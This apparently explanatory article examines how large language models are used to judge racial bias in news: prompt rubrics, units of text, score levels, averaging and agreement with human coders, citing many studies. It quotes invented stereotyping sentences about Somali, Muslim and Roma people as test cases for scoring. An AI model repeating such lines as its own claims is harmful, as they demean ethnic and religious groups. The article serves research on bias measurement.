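# Using large language models to judge racial bias in news text: rubrics, score levels and reliability

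## What does it mean to ask a language model whether a news story is racially biased?

Racial bias in news is unfair treatment of a racial, ethnic or religious group in the way journalists choose, word and illustrate their stories. Communication researchers have studied it for decades, mostly by training people to read or watch the news and fill in coding sheets. In the last few years, researchers and campaign groups have used large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of this work. They give the model a piece of news text with written instructions, and the model returns a grade.

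Suppose a crime report contains this paragraph: "Police arrested two men on Tuesday after a series of burglaries in Eastfield. The district has had this sort of trouble ever since Somali families began to settle there." The model gives it a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 2, quotes the second sentence, and briefly explains that the sentence blames an ethnic group for crime without offering evidence. Kuo, Chu and colleagues (2025) applied this format to 552,883 paragraphs of American crime news in *Neutralizing the Narrative*.

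An LLM judge is a language model used to grade or label text instead of writing it. Its rubric consists of the written criteria, the score levels and the rules for the output. In this example, level 0 means little or no bias, level 1 means moderate bias, such as a subtle stereotype, and level 2 means open prejudice. The unit is the text that receives one score, which is a paragraph here but can also be a sentence or a whole article. The sentence the model copies from the text is the evidence span, and the reason it gives for the score is the justification.

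Researchers usually check the judge against a human reference label. Kuo and colleagues had five people score each paragraph and took the majority vote. If three of five readers give the Eastfield paragraph a 1, its label is 1, and a judge that answers 1 counts as correct. The label doesn't record that two readers disagreed, and readers often disagree about racial bias.

A score of 1 is therefore a claim about the story's wording. It is not evidence of what the reporter intended or of how the newspaper treats Somali people in its other stories. Those other stories matter because much of what researchers have called racial bias in news cannot be found in any single story.

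### What researchers have counted as racial bias

*Decoding News Bias* (2025), a study of bias labelling with LLMs, describes racial bias as content that "favors or marginalizes certain racial or cultural groups". This description covers several kinds of bias, and an LLM judge is much more likely to find some than others.

Derogatory wording, such as slurs, insults and comparisons of people with animals, is easy to identify. But a stereotype or generalisation can be expressed without any rude words. A search for slurs would not flag the Eastfield sentence, yet it treats a whole group as the cause of what two men did, without even stating that the men were Somali.

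Selective framing can bias news even when the material is true. *Overrepresentation and Underrepresentation of African Americans and Latinos as Lawbreakers on Television* (Dixon and Linz, 2000) describes a 1992 study in which the political scientist Robert Entman examined 55 days of local television news in Chicago. The broadcasts showed 38% of accused Black people physically held by a police officer, compared with 18% of accused white people. They named 49% of the Black suspects and 65% of the white suspects. Entman read this as more dehumanised treatment of Black suspects, although each clip on its own only shows an arrest.

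Omission is harder still to see, since the evidence is what the journalists left out. In *Race and Poverty in America*, Gilens (1996) coded the people pictured in all 182 poverty stories that *Time*, *Newsweek* and *U.S. News & World Report* ran from 1988 to 1992. African Americans made up 62% of the pictured poor people whose race was clear, but 29% of the country's poor. People over 64, who draw the most public sympathy, were 11% of the country's poor but only 13 of the 635 poor people pictured, and two of those 13 were Black. The magazines also underrepresented poor people with jobs. Among poor Black adults of working age, 42% had a job, compared with 12% of those pictured. For other poor adults, the figures were 54% and 27%. Photographs in the same three magazines from 1992 to 2010 again showed too many African Americans among the poor, and too few Hispanic people, according to *Pre-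 and Post-Welfare Reform Media Portrayals of Poverty in the United States* (2015).

The best-known finding in this literature is about over-representation, which means showing members of a minority as criminal suspects more often than the facts justify. Dixon and Linz took a composite week of local news, made up of 116 programmes shown on Los Angeles stations in 1995 and 1996, and compared the people on screen with official records for Los Angeles and Orange counties.

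| Group | Perpetrators on TV | Arrests | Police officers on TV | Police officers employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 37% | 21% | 14% | 11% |
| Latino | 29% | 47% | 10% | 25% |
| White | 21% | 28% | 69% | 59% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 7% | 5% |

They made three kinds of comparison. An intergroup comparison is between groups in the same role on screen, such as 69 Black, 55 Latino and 40 white perpetrators. An interrole comparison is between perpetrators and police officers of the same group. There were 3.83 Black perpetrators for every Black officer and 0.43 white perpetrators for every white officer. An interreality comparison is between the people shown on screen and outside records, as in the table.

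The Latino figures show how much the result depends on the choice of benchmark. Latino perpetrators outnumbered white ones on television, which looks like bias against Latinos, but they appeared far less often than arrest figures would predict. Arrest figures are also a doubtful benchmark, as Dixon and Linz concede, because discrimination may affect who gets arrested. If police arrest Black people too readily, then the 21% arrest figure is too high, and television overstated the Black share of perpetrators by more than 16 points.

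Such findings also go out of date. According to The Journalist's Resource's *Racial bias and news media reporting*, Dixon studied Los Angeles again using broadcasts from 2008 to 2012, and this time Black people appeared as perpetrators about as often as the crime data would predict. White people were 35% of homicide victims on television and 13% in crime reports.

### Bias in one story and bias across many

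A newspaper publishes ten robbery reports, four about Black suspects and six about white suspects. Apart from differences in age, the reports on Black suspects say "Police arrested a 24-year-old Black man" and the other six say "Police arrested a 24-year-old man". No sentence in any of them is false or insulting, so an LLM judge that receives the reports one at a time should give each a 0. Averaging these scores cannot reveal that the reports mention race only when the suspect is Black, because each score is based on a single report.

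Counting across the ten reports reveals the pattern. The newspaper named race for all four Black suspects and for none of the six white ones. If an editor had named race in four reports picked at random, the chance of picking exactly the four about Black suspects would be 1 in 210, because there are 210 ways to choose four reports from ten.

A model given all ten reports together could notice that every man whose race is mentioned is Black. But six of the reports give no race, and nothing in their text shows that those men were white. Someone has to supply that information from photographs, court records or police statistics.

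German crime reporting is a real example, although it concerns nationality and ethnic origin more than race. The journalism professor Thomas Hestermann analysed 330 newspaper articles and 168 television reports on violent crime from January to April 2025. In DW's *German media bias falsely inflates crime by foreigners* (2025), he reports that whenever the conservative *Die Welt* or the left-leaning *taz* named a suspect's origin, the suspect was foreign. Overall, the media in the study mentioned foreign suspects about three times as often as their share in police statistics would suggest.

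Loecher, in *When “Overrepresentation” Is a Statistical Illusion*, objects that news coverage depends on how rare, frightening or symbolic an event is, so a gap between coverage and police statistics does not prove unfairness. This is a strong objection to counts of which crimes reach the news, but a weaker one to the naming pattern, which compares only crimes that the newspaper had already decided to cover.

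There is also some evidence that readers respond to the pattern. In July 2016 the *Sächsische Zeitung*, a newspaper in Saxony, announced that it would name the origin of all offenders, including Germans. Keita, Renault and Valette (2022), in *The Usual Suspects*, combined a long-running household survey with 402,819 crime articles and found that naming every offender's origin reduced native Germans' concern about immigration. A judge told to flag needless mentions of ethnicity might well have marked the newspaper down for this policy.

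### Counting across a corpus: the New York Times and Fox News

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of Racial and Gender Bias in New York Times*, Ibrahim, Zaffar and colleagues (2024) used the counting approach on 256,770 articles from the *New York Times* and 184,551 from Fox News, published between 2012 and 2022. One language model identified which of six racial groups an article discussed and which of 25 topics it belonged to. Two others labelled its emotion and its sentiment, positive or negative. GPT-4, an LLM from OpenAI, gave one-word answers to two questions about each article: what race is the victim, if there is one, and what race is the perpetrator? The researchers did not ask any model whether an article was biased.

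The findings come from tallies of these labels. At the *Times*, 93.6% of articles on terrorism concerned Middle Eastern people or groups, compared with 95.4% at Fox. The outlets differed more on disease. More than 60% of Fox's articles on the topic concerned Asian people, compared with 34.7% at the *Times*, a link that coincided with the COVID-19 pandemic. Fox's coverage was also less balanced in tone. The shares of positive and negative articles about a racial group differed by an average of 10.36 percentage points at Fox and 4.25 at the *Times*.

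The tallies of victims and perpetrators are the hardest to interpret. In articles with a Black victim, the perpetrator was white 92% of the time at the *Times* and 76% at Fox. In Fox's articles with a white victim, the perpetrator was Middle Eastern half the time. The articles behind the first two figures include coverage of the killing of George Floyd, the Charleston church shooting and the history of slavery, so those figures may reflect the events covered rather than bias against white people. Ibrahim and colleagues compare groups with groups and one outlet with the other, but they have no interreality comparison, which would check the text against an outside record of who did what to whom. Their figures therefore describe the two bodies of coverage well but leave open whether either is unfair.

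The labels are also imperfect. Five people checked samples of the output, and the models matched their majority vote on 73% of the labels for race, 71% for victims, 79% for perpetrators and 85% for topics. Because roughly one race label in four is wrong, a gap of a few points between the outlets is weak evidence of a real difference. The gap on disease is too wide for labeling errors to explain, unless the errors lean in one direction.

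### Why researchers turned to LLM judges

The main reason to use LLMs is the volume of text. Dixon and Linz gave ten students about 30 hours of instruction so that they could code 116 programmes. Kuo and colleagues scored half a million paragraphs of crime news. At a minute per paragraph, one person would need some 9,200 hours to read them, which is more than four years of full-time work, and having five readers per paragraph would take five times as many hours. Kuo and colleagues also object that human coding is subjective and inconsistent, but they then judge the models against human votes, which weakens this argument for LLMs.

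Before LLMs, researchers automated text analysis first with word lists, which count terms from a fixed dictionary, and then with classifiers, which are smaller models fitted to many human-labelled examples of one task. A word list misses anything not on it, and a classifier usually needs fresh labels for each new question.

Because of those limits, *The Police as Gatekeepers of Information* (Elshehawy, Frey and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM to find hints of a suspect's foreign origin in about one million German police press releases. The releases are not news stories, but local papers often reprint them word for word. Hundreds of people had written them, and many of the hints were implicit. GPT-4o answered only a narrow factual question about each release, whether it contained such a hint, and the researchers looked for bias themselves in the counts. The share of releases with a hint rose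 by about three percentage points in the days before state elections.

An LLM judge works from a definition of racial bias written in a few lines of ordinary language. Anyone can rewrite those lines in minutes, with no new training data, so the method is easy to adapt. But its judgments depend heavily on the wording of the definition and on the model, which can apply racial stereotypes of its own to the text, as Törnberg (2026) found in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*.

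## How is the instruction to the model written, step by step?

A researcher controls an LLM judge through a prompt, the text that goes to the model each time. It contains the rubric, which stays the same, and the piece of news to score, which changes. Kuo and colleagues print the whole prompt from their study of American crime news in an appendix. For each paragraph, the model has to do seven things:

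1. Name the main topic in one or two words.
2. Answer yes or no: is the writing biased against certain racial or religious groups?
3. Score the bias from 0 to 2.
4. Copy out the biased sentences in full.
5. Explain briefly why each sentence is biased.
6. Sum up the reason in fewer than five words.
7. Explain how to rewrite the biased sentence.

A closing note restricts the task to "race related bias in crime". The model must return its answers as JSON, a text format with named fields that a program can read.

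The following paragraph is invented:

> Police charged a 31-year-old man on Friday with stabbing two people in Northgate. He worships at the mosque behind the Rose & Crown, and attacks like this surprise nobody who knows the Muslims there.

The answer below is invented too, but it is a plausible one for a model that follows the seven steps:

```
{
  "Main Topic": "stabbing",
  "Bias Detected": "yes",
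  "Bias Score": "1",
  "Biased Sentences": "He worships at the mosque behind the Rose & Crown, and attacks like this surprise nobody who knows the Muslims there.",
  "Bias Justification": "Suggests without evidence that Muslims at the mosque are prone to violence.",
  "Bias Summary": "links Muslims with violence",
  "Bias Removal": "Delete the mosque and the claim about Muslims."
}
```

### What each step is for and what can go wrong

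Researchers can use the topic to sort the results afterwards, for instance to drop paragraphs that have nothing to do with crime. But the topic is free text, so the model might label one report "stabbing" and the next "knife crime", and someone then has to merge the two before counting. A fixed list of topics would avoid this.

The yes/no answer works as a quick filter, but it overlaps with the score, so the two can conflict. Level 0 covers negligible bias as well as none, so a model that notices a trace of bias could reasonably answer "yes" and 0. Researchers need a rule for such cases. *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether models can find wording in news that triggers readers' cognitive biases, requires each answer to list the biases in the article. This list should match the biases attached to the quoted passages, and when the two differ, the researchers combine them. Kuo and colleagues'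 prompt has no such rule, but they selected biased paragraphs by score, so they could have dropped the yes/no question.

That question also specifies who the bias must be against. The examples are African Americans, Hispanic people, Asians, Muslims, immigrants, Native Americans, refugees, Middle Eastern people and minorities, plus any other "marginalized racial groups you can think of". Muslims are the only religious group listed, and the final phrase adds only racial groups. A model may or may not count Jews or Sikhs as "minorities".

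Leaving a group out of a definition can change a model's judgments, though the evidence comes from hate speech, not news. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) gave four models 421 sentence patterns, most of them hateful, and changed only the group that each sentence was about. They then added a definition that listed the protected groups but left out immigrants. With the definition, one model, Hy4 Preview, missed 13 hateful sentences about immigrants that it had caught before, and its explanations cited the omission. Including a group had less effect. Two of the models still missed more attacks on women than identical attacks on other groups, even though the definition listed sex.

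The score turns the judgement into a number that researchers can average. In this prompt, the score comes before the evidence. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so unless it is one of the newer models that reason before answering, it produces the score before it has copied a sentence or given a reason. Moving the score to the end would at least let it depend on the evidence.

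Copying whole sentences makes the evidence easy to check, because a program can search for them in the original paragraph. The separator is the weak point, because Kuo and colleagues have the model put an "&" between sentences, and news text already contains plenty of these. A program that splits the example at every "&" would get two fragments, one ending in "the Rose" and the other starting with "Crown". It would then have two pieces of evidence but only one justification, so it could no longer match justifications to sentences by their order. Using a JSON list instead would solve both problems.

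The four-word summary is useful for grouping similar cases, but it is as loosely worded as the topic. The proposed fix is even less useful, because Kuo and colleagues did the rewriting with three separate prompts, which work from the full paragraph. Asking for a fix also presupposes bias, and the prompt has no instruction for what to write when the score is 0.

Putting all seven steps into one prompt saves money. With one call per step, a single model would have needed about 3.9 million calls for the 552,883 paragraphs. Combining the steps probably reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) had eight models label tweets on several questions at once. Seven of them stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their accuracy on one question at a time when given ten questions, and lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points when given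 25.

However, those models only had to pick labels, which is less work than copying sentences and writing reasons. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that Kuo and colleagues also used, on hard maths problems. The model did significantly worse with a long JSON template containing redundant fields than with OpenAI's plain JSON setting. Solving maths problems is very different from judging racial bias, but the result is still a reason to cut unneeded fields.

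The JSON itself can also fail. It uses quotation marks to show where a field begins and ends, and news paragraphs often contain quotations. Unless the model puts a backslash before each copied quotation mark, the program cannot read the answer. Some models also add other text around the JSON. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), most models included the requested JSON, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. Gemini 1.5 Pro, another of the six models in the crime-news study, had trouble producing even a simple JSON object reliably. Researchers should report how many answers they lost to these formatting problems, because paragraphs with quotations may be more likely to be lost.

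### Does religion count?

The invented paragraph is about Muslims and mentions nobody's race or origin. The yes/no question covers "racial or religious groups", so it counts there. But the descriptions of the score levels refer only to racial groups, and the closing note orders the model to ignore biases "that are not related to race" and report no bias. This leaves three answers that a model could defend:

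| How the model reads the prompt | Bias Detected | Bias Score | Biased Sentences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Religion counts throughout | yes | 1 | the mosque sentence |
| Only race counts | no | 0 | none |
| Religion counts for the yes/no question but not for the score | yes | 0 | the mosque sentence |

I lean towards neither of the first two as the correct reading of the prompt.

In favor of the first, the prompt's list names Muslims, and hostility to Muslims often falls on people because of their looks or origin. In favor of the second, Muslims are not a race, and the note with "IGNORE" in capitals comes last.

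Whether the instruction counts religious stereotypes as racial bias changes the totals. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 paragraphs in a newspaper stereotype a racial group and another 10 stereotype Muslims without mentioning race. A perfect judge would flag 30 paragraphs per 1,000 if religion counts and 20 if it doesn't, so excluding religion would lower the newspaper's measured bias by a third.

A model given conflicting instructions is unlikely to point out the conflict. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) gave five models prompts with two opposing roles of equal standing, such as buyer and seller. Asked directly whether the roles were compatible, the models acknowledged the conflict 72% of the time. When they had a task to do, they mentioned it in only 22% of answers, and in 45% they followed one role and dropped the other. The five models included GPT-4o mini and Llama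 3.1 8B, which Kuo and colleagues also used. *ConInstruct* (2025) reports that models could detect conflicting requirements for a piece of writing but mostly did not tell the user. Neither experiment used a scoring rubric, but a rubric with a fixed JSON template leaves even less room to mention a conflict.

A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether the definition in its instructions fits the task. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had models label toxic comments using definitions borrowed from other datasets. With narrow definitions, which required an attack on a group, the models flagged too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With broad definitions, they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% throughout.

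Researchers can look for such conflicts before they score a whole archive. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, suggest running the model on texts that people have already labelled, finding the categories it confuses, and reading five to ten of the disputed cases. The researchers then decide whether the error lies in the model's answer, the written rule or the human label, or whether the rules leave open a question that an expert must settle. They rewrite a rule only if it is at fault, then test the new version on fresh texts.

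Tai and Li give the example of a set of rules for labelling political statements about European summits. One clause classed remarks about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, but other guidance allowed such remarks to count as claiming or sharing credit. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 70 statements as descriptive, and 29 of them belonged in other categories according to the human labels. After Tai and Li rewrote the clause, the model's F1 score for credit-sharing rose from 0.589 to 0.653 on new texts. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed cases and false alarms.) The gain is modest and may not carry over to other models, since a further rewrite that helped Google's Gemma made Llama worse.

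Researchers can fix the crime-news prompt by deciding whether religion counts and then using the same words in the yes/no question, the score levels and the closing note. The category name should match too. *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) deliberately attached definitions to the wrong labels, as if "rally" were given the definition of "march". On reports of protests, the small model Mistral 7B stuck to the original label 56% of the time and followed the supplied definition 11% of the time. This is an extreme test, but if researchers want religion to count, "racial or religious bias" is a safer name than "racial bias" with an unusual definition.

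### Where the paper and the prompt differ

Kuo and colleagues write in their method section that they prompted the models to look for loaded language, selective framing, emotional appeals and the omission of critical information. The printed prompt, which they call the exact one, lists none of these. Some of its wording is close, since level 1 includes "imbalanced representation" and the justification can refer to tone, but nothing in it corresponds to omission. Either the method section describes the prompt loosely or the models received a different version. If the printed prompt is the one they used, they didn't ask the models about missing information, so a score of 0 is not evidence that a paragraph left nothing out.

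The words "in crime" are also unclear. They could cover any racial bias in a crime report, or only bias that connects a group with crime. For example, a report on a robbery might say that refugee children are lowering standards in local schools. This is biased against refugees but doesn't connect them with crime, so two models could both follow the note and give the report different scores.

Kuo and colleagues count biased quotations as biased language even when the reporter is not to blame, for example when they quote a politician's slur to expose it. The paper states this rule elsewhere, but the detection prompt does not include it.

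*The "10th Juror"* (2026), which concerns biased sentences in Dutch policy documents, includes a much more explicit prompt. A sentence with a prohibited term counts as biased unless it quotes the term directly or uses it to explain or criticise harmful language. A sentence without such a term must meet two conditions to count as biased: it shows stereotyping, exclusion, power imbalance or prejudice, and it directs this at a specific social group that it names or clearly implies. Separating the conditions lets people see which one they disagree about, though they can still disagree about what counts as a stereotype.

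### Seven kinds of bias in one call

*Decoding News Bias* uses a much less demanding prompt. GPT-4o mini received each article's title and full text in a single call and marked seven kinds of bias as present (1) or absent (0): political, gender, entity (for or against a person or organisation), racial, religious, regional and sensational. It labelled 9,790 articles in about six hours.

Racial and religious bias have separate labels, so the model can give the mosque paragraph a 1 for religious bias and a 0 for racial bias. Researchers who care about both can combine the labels later, and those who care only about race can ignore the religious label. This works better than a single score with a disputed scope.

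The definitions are weaker. Each is one short line, and racial bias is defined as commentary that "singles out an ethnicity, race, or culture unfairly". The definition in the body of the paper also covers nationality and favouring a group. The model received only the shorter version, so it had no instruction to flag an article that needlessly mentions a suspect's nationality. The line on religious bias is too broad because it covers criticism of a religion even when the criticism is fair, so an accurate report on the Catholic Church's critics could count as biased.

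The prompt also has smaller flaws. It calls for a severity rating, but a score of 0 or 1 can only show whether bias is present. The appendix describes nine kinds of bias, including rumour and inconsistent content, but the printed prompt has seven. Because the model gives no evidence or reasons, readers cannot see which sentence led to a label, which makes the study's labelling errors harder to trace.

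An earlier project relied more on people. Raza, Rahman and Ghughe (2024), in *Dataset Annotation and Model Building for Identifying Biases in News Narratives*, had five experts write rules for spotting bias. One rule, for emotive language, would tag "disastrous" and "chaos" in a sentence about government policy. Raza and colleagues condensed the rules into one prompt for GPT-3.5, added five worked examples and had the model judge each sentence. Five experts and two students then spent two months checking the results for 4,000 articles. The scope is also confused in this project, because Raza and colleagues describe the data as focused on racial slurs and biases in political speeches, but their prompt covers only political bias.

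Kuo and colleagues' prompt contains no worked examples. Adding some would probably help show where one score level ends and the next begins, but the examples need as much care as the rules. When Mishra and colleagues changed the labels on example texts, the models' answers shifted with the labels, even though the same prompt included written definitions.

### Sentence, paragraph or article

Kuo and colleagues cut more than 30,000 articles into paragraphs, roughly 18 per article. A score of 1 therefore points to a particular place in the story. A single score for a whole article would not distinguish one careless sentence from bias throughout. Paragraphs are also short enough for five people to read one in a few minutes of combined time.

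But a paragraph often depends on the ones before it. For example, the invented sentence "Neighbours said the trouble began when they moved in" is an ethnic stereotype if the previous paragraph was about Somali families, but not if it was about two students with a drum kit. A model given only the one paragraph has to guess who "they" are, and so do the human readers who check its answer. The model and the readers may agree and still be wrong about the article.

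The inclusion of balanced representation of all racial groups in level 0 is also a problem, because a paragraph about the arrest of one Black man has nobody else in it. A model that applies the rubric strictly could mark the paragraph down for that, and it would have to ignore part of the rubric to score the paragraph sensibly.

Researchers can instead give the model the whole article and ask for a separate score for each paragraph. The model then has the context to work out who "they" refers to, and the researchers can still see which paragraphs are biased. This also avoids sending the rubric 18 times per article, although the model has to keep 18 judgements separate in one answer.

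Some omissions cannot be detected even from the whole article. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) gives the example of a story reporting that crime in a district rose by 15% in a quarter, without mentioning that the police had changed how they recorded incidents. If the judge is given only one paragraph, it cannot check whether the explanation comes later. The whole article makes that check possible, but recognizing that an explanation is missing still requires outside knowledge of the change.

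Other coverage of the same events can supply some of that knowledge. *What's in the News?* (2025) proposes detecting omissions by comparing articles, using paraphrase detection to trace which information one outlet took from another and which it dropped. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) describes an LLM tool that labels whole articles from many publishers every day and treats story selection separately from framing. A similar check for racial bias would compare several outlets' reports on the same arrest to see which mentioned the suspect's race and which left out that police later released him.

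## How many score levels should there be, and what separates them?

Once researchers have chosen a unit, they have to decide how finely the judge should grade it. A finer scale can record more about each paragraph, but only if the judge can tell the levels apart. Four kinds of scale are in use:

| Scale | What the result keeps | What the judge has to decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes or no | Whether the text is biased enough to flag | Where "biased enough" begins |
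| Three described levels | Roughly how serious the bias is | Which description fits best |
| A long numeric scale, such as 0 to 100 | Small differences between texts, if the judge uses the numbers consistently | An exact number, usually without a description for each one |
| A count of indicators | How many faults from a list are present, and which ones if the researchers save each answer | A separate yes or no for every fault |

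A yes/no label treats a slur and a faint stereotype alike, but its totals are easy to interpret. If the judge answers "yes" for 30 of 1,000 paragraphs, it has flagged 3% of them. An average score of 12 on a 0–100 scale doesn't have as clear a meaning.

Researchers can also collect scores on a finer scale and convert them to yes/no labels later. *Development and Benchmarking of a Blended Human-AI Qualitative Research Assistant* (2025) describes a tool that labels document excerpts by theme. In one version, the model rated each excerpt's relevance from 1 to 10, and the researchers picked the cut-off with the highest Cohen's kappa for each theme. This lets researchers see which excerpts each cut-off would include before they choose one. But a cut-off chosen and tested on the same human labels will look better than it is, so researchers need to test it on new texts.

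Counting the criteria a story meets replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) is the closest worked-out example. It assigns each criterion a whole number of points between −10 and 10, and a medical answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets. Without weights, a news story with a needless mention of ethnicity and a one-sided choice of quotations would score 2, while a story with a single slur would score 1. Researchers who add weights have to justify them, for example by explaining why a slur is five times as bad as a needless mention. They can also set a cut-off on the count, as the Centre for Media Monitoring, a British group that tracks coverage of Muslims, does with its two-of-five rule.

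### Where the crime-news levels begin and end

Kuo and colleagues' scale runs from little or no bias at 0 to open prejudice at 2, but the full descriptions cover more than that. Level 1 includes generalisations about a racial group and imbalanced representation as well as subtle stereotypes, as long as nothing in the text is openly discriminatory. Level 2 includes derogatory language, harmful stereotypes and clearly discriminatory statements. Three invented sentences test the borders:

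| Sentence | Defensible scores | Reason for the doubt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Police charged a Vietnamese man with stealing a bicycle. | 0 or 1 | His origin is irrelevant, but the sentence contains no stereotype or generalisation. |
| Young Somali men settle their arguments with knives. | 1 or 2 | It is a generalisation without a rude word, and also a harmful stereotype. |
| The councillor called Roma families "vermin", and half the audience walked out. | 0 or 2 | The word is derogatory, but the reporter is exposing it. |

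None of the three descriptions mentions needless references to origin, so a judge can mark down the bicycle sentence only by loosely interpreting the phrase about imbalanced representation.

The knife sentence is hard to score because levels 1 and 2 differ both in how openly the text expresses prejudice and in how much harm it could do. These often rise together, but a calm, polite article can argue that an ethnic group is violent by nature. A judge would give that article a 1 if it went by tone and a 2 if it went by content. The word "harmful" doesn't help a judge choose between the levels, because it is hard to think of a harmless stereotype about an ethnic group and crime.

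Level 1 also covers three different faults. A report might hint at a stereotype by noting that a burgled shop is "close to the Roma camp". It might generalise, as the knife sentence does. Or it might quote three shopkeepers who blame the camp for thefts and nobody who lives there. An editor would fix the first report by cutting a phrase, the second by dropping a false claim and the third by having a reporter visit the camp. All three get the same score, so a newspaper with 30 paragraphs at level 1 can't tell from the scores what it is doing wrong. The shared score can also hide disagreement. If a human reader gives a paragraph a 1 for a stereotype and the judge gives it a 1 for imbalance, they count as agreeing.

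Researchers could avoid this by having the judge answer yes or no for each fault and using a program to compute the level from the answers. Readers could then inspect the rule for combining the answers, and researchers could change it without running the model again.

The councillor sentence can reach level 2 because the description requires only that the content uses derogatory language, whoever is speaking. Counting quotations makes sense for a browser extension for readers who want to avoid such language altogether, one use Kuo and colleagues have in mind. It makes less sense for comparing publishers, because a newspaper that investigates racism will quote more derogatory language.

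A news rubric could have one field for the severity of the language and another for whether the article endorses it, reports it neutrally or challenges it. Staab, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) made a similar separation for chatbot answers in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs*. They put the same question to a chatbot several times, changing only the sex, race or religion of the person asking. An LLM judge then scored the strength of any bias from 1 to 5 and, separately, how far the answers acknowledged and discussed that bias. When they left out the acknowledgement score, their method gave too much weight to questions whose answers discussed bias appropriately.

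### What averaging 0, 1 and 2 assumes

Kuo and colleagues compare publishers by their average score per paragraph. Averaging treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 1 to 2, so two paragraphs with subtle stereotypes count as much as one openly racist paragraph. The level descriptions don't support this, because they rank the levels without defining the distance between them.

Suppose that two outlets each publish 1,000 paragraphs:

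| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet A | 960 | 40 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Outlet B | 980 | 0 | 20 | 0.04 |

Outlet A has a habit of careless phrasing, and Outlet B prints open prejudice in one paragraph out of 50. Their averages are equal only because level 2 is worth two points. If level 2 is worth *w* points instead, Outlet A's average stays at 0.04 and Outlet B's becomes 0.02 × *w*. At five points, Outlet B's average is 0.10 and Outlet B looks far worse. At any value below two, Outlet A looks worse. The t-tests that Kuo and colleagues ran on their averages can't show how many points level 2 should be worth, since a t-test only checks whether the difference between the averages could be chance.

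It is safer to publish the share of paragraphs at each level. Readers can sometimes use these shares to rank two outlets without choosing exact weights. If one outlet has a larger share of paragraphs at level 1 or above and also a larger share at level 2, its average is higher under every weighting that makes level 2 at least as bad as level 1. Outlets A and B can't be ranked this way, because A has a larger share of flagged paragraphs and B has a larger share of extreme ones. Which outlet is worse is then a moral question, and the researchers should say so.

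Staab and colleagues multiply the bias score by factors that get smaller the more the answers acknowledge the bias and the more relevant the bias is to the question, and they reduce the score further for refusals. A bias score of 4 therefore counts twice as much as a 2, although nothing shows that the bias is twice as strong. Answers with no bias get a 1, not a 0, and can still have an overall score of 0.64. They checked that their ranking of chatbots stayed stable when they varied the weights and components. A ranking of newspapers by average score needs the same check.

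### Do longer scales help?

Longer scales add less detail than their length suggests. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score the quality of 15,406 chatbot answers on three scales: yes/no, 1 to 5, and 0 to 100. On the 0 to 100 scale, the judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible numbers, and 75% to nearly 100% of their scores were multiples of five.

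One measure of how much detail was left is how often two answers picked at random got the same score. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge, this happened 14.3% of the time on the 0–100 scale. Seven equally used levels would produce the same rate, since 1 divided by 0.143 is about 7. The 1–5 scale was equivalent to 4.2 levels. Across the three judges and two ways of calculating the equivalent number, the 0–100 scale had 7 to 12 levels. That is two to three times as many as the 1–5 scale, although the 0–100 scale has about 20 times as many possible scores.

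The yes/no format did badly at picking out the best answer to each question. At least two of the about four answers per question tied for first place 77–78% of the time, compared with 40–47% on the 0–100 scale. An editor who wants to find the ten worst paragraphs of the month would have the same trouble with yes/no labels, but ties don't matter if a researcher only wants to know what share of paragraphs is biased.

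Most paragraphs in crime news contain no racial bias, so a longer scale would separate few of them. If 970 of 1,000 paragraphs got a 0, 25 got a 1 and 5 got a 2, two paragraphs picked at random would tie 94% of the time. Dividing 1 by that probability shows that the three levels would be equivalent to only 1.06 equally used levels. A 0–100 scale would barely change this if the same 970 paragraphs still got a 0, because it could only sort the remaining 30 more finely.

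Gondara and colleagues recommend a 1–5 or 0–100 scale over yes/no, but they compared the judges with earlier GPT-4 scores, not with people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The items came from six tasks, including judging toxic statements about minorities, but none involved racial bias in news.

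The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater is consistently harsher or uses more of the scale. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. For toxicity, the task closest to racial bias, the figures were 0.862, 0.834 and 0.832. The 0–10 scale had the lowest agreement on five of the six tasks and the highest on the sixth, grading chatbot conversations.

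The experiment gives modest support for a short scale. The 0–5 scale did only slightly better than 0–100, each task had only 25 items, and scores from the smallest model, Mistral 7B, agreed best with people's scores on 0–100. Raters could also give fractions such as 3.5, so the 0–5 scale had many more than six possible scores. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the range of numbers, not the number of levels, and doesn't show whether three levels are better than two or five.

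Agreement figures can also make a coarse scale look better than it is. If researchers merge levels 1 and 2, pairs of scores that already matched still match, and any pair with one 1 and one 2 now matches too. The exact-match rate therefore can't fall, even though the scores carry less information.

### When people and the judge use different parts of the scale

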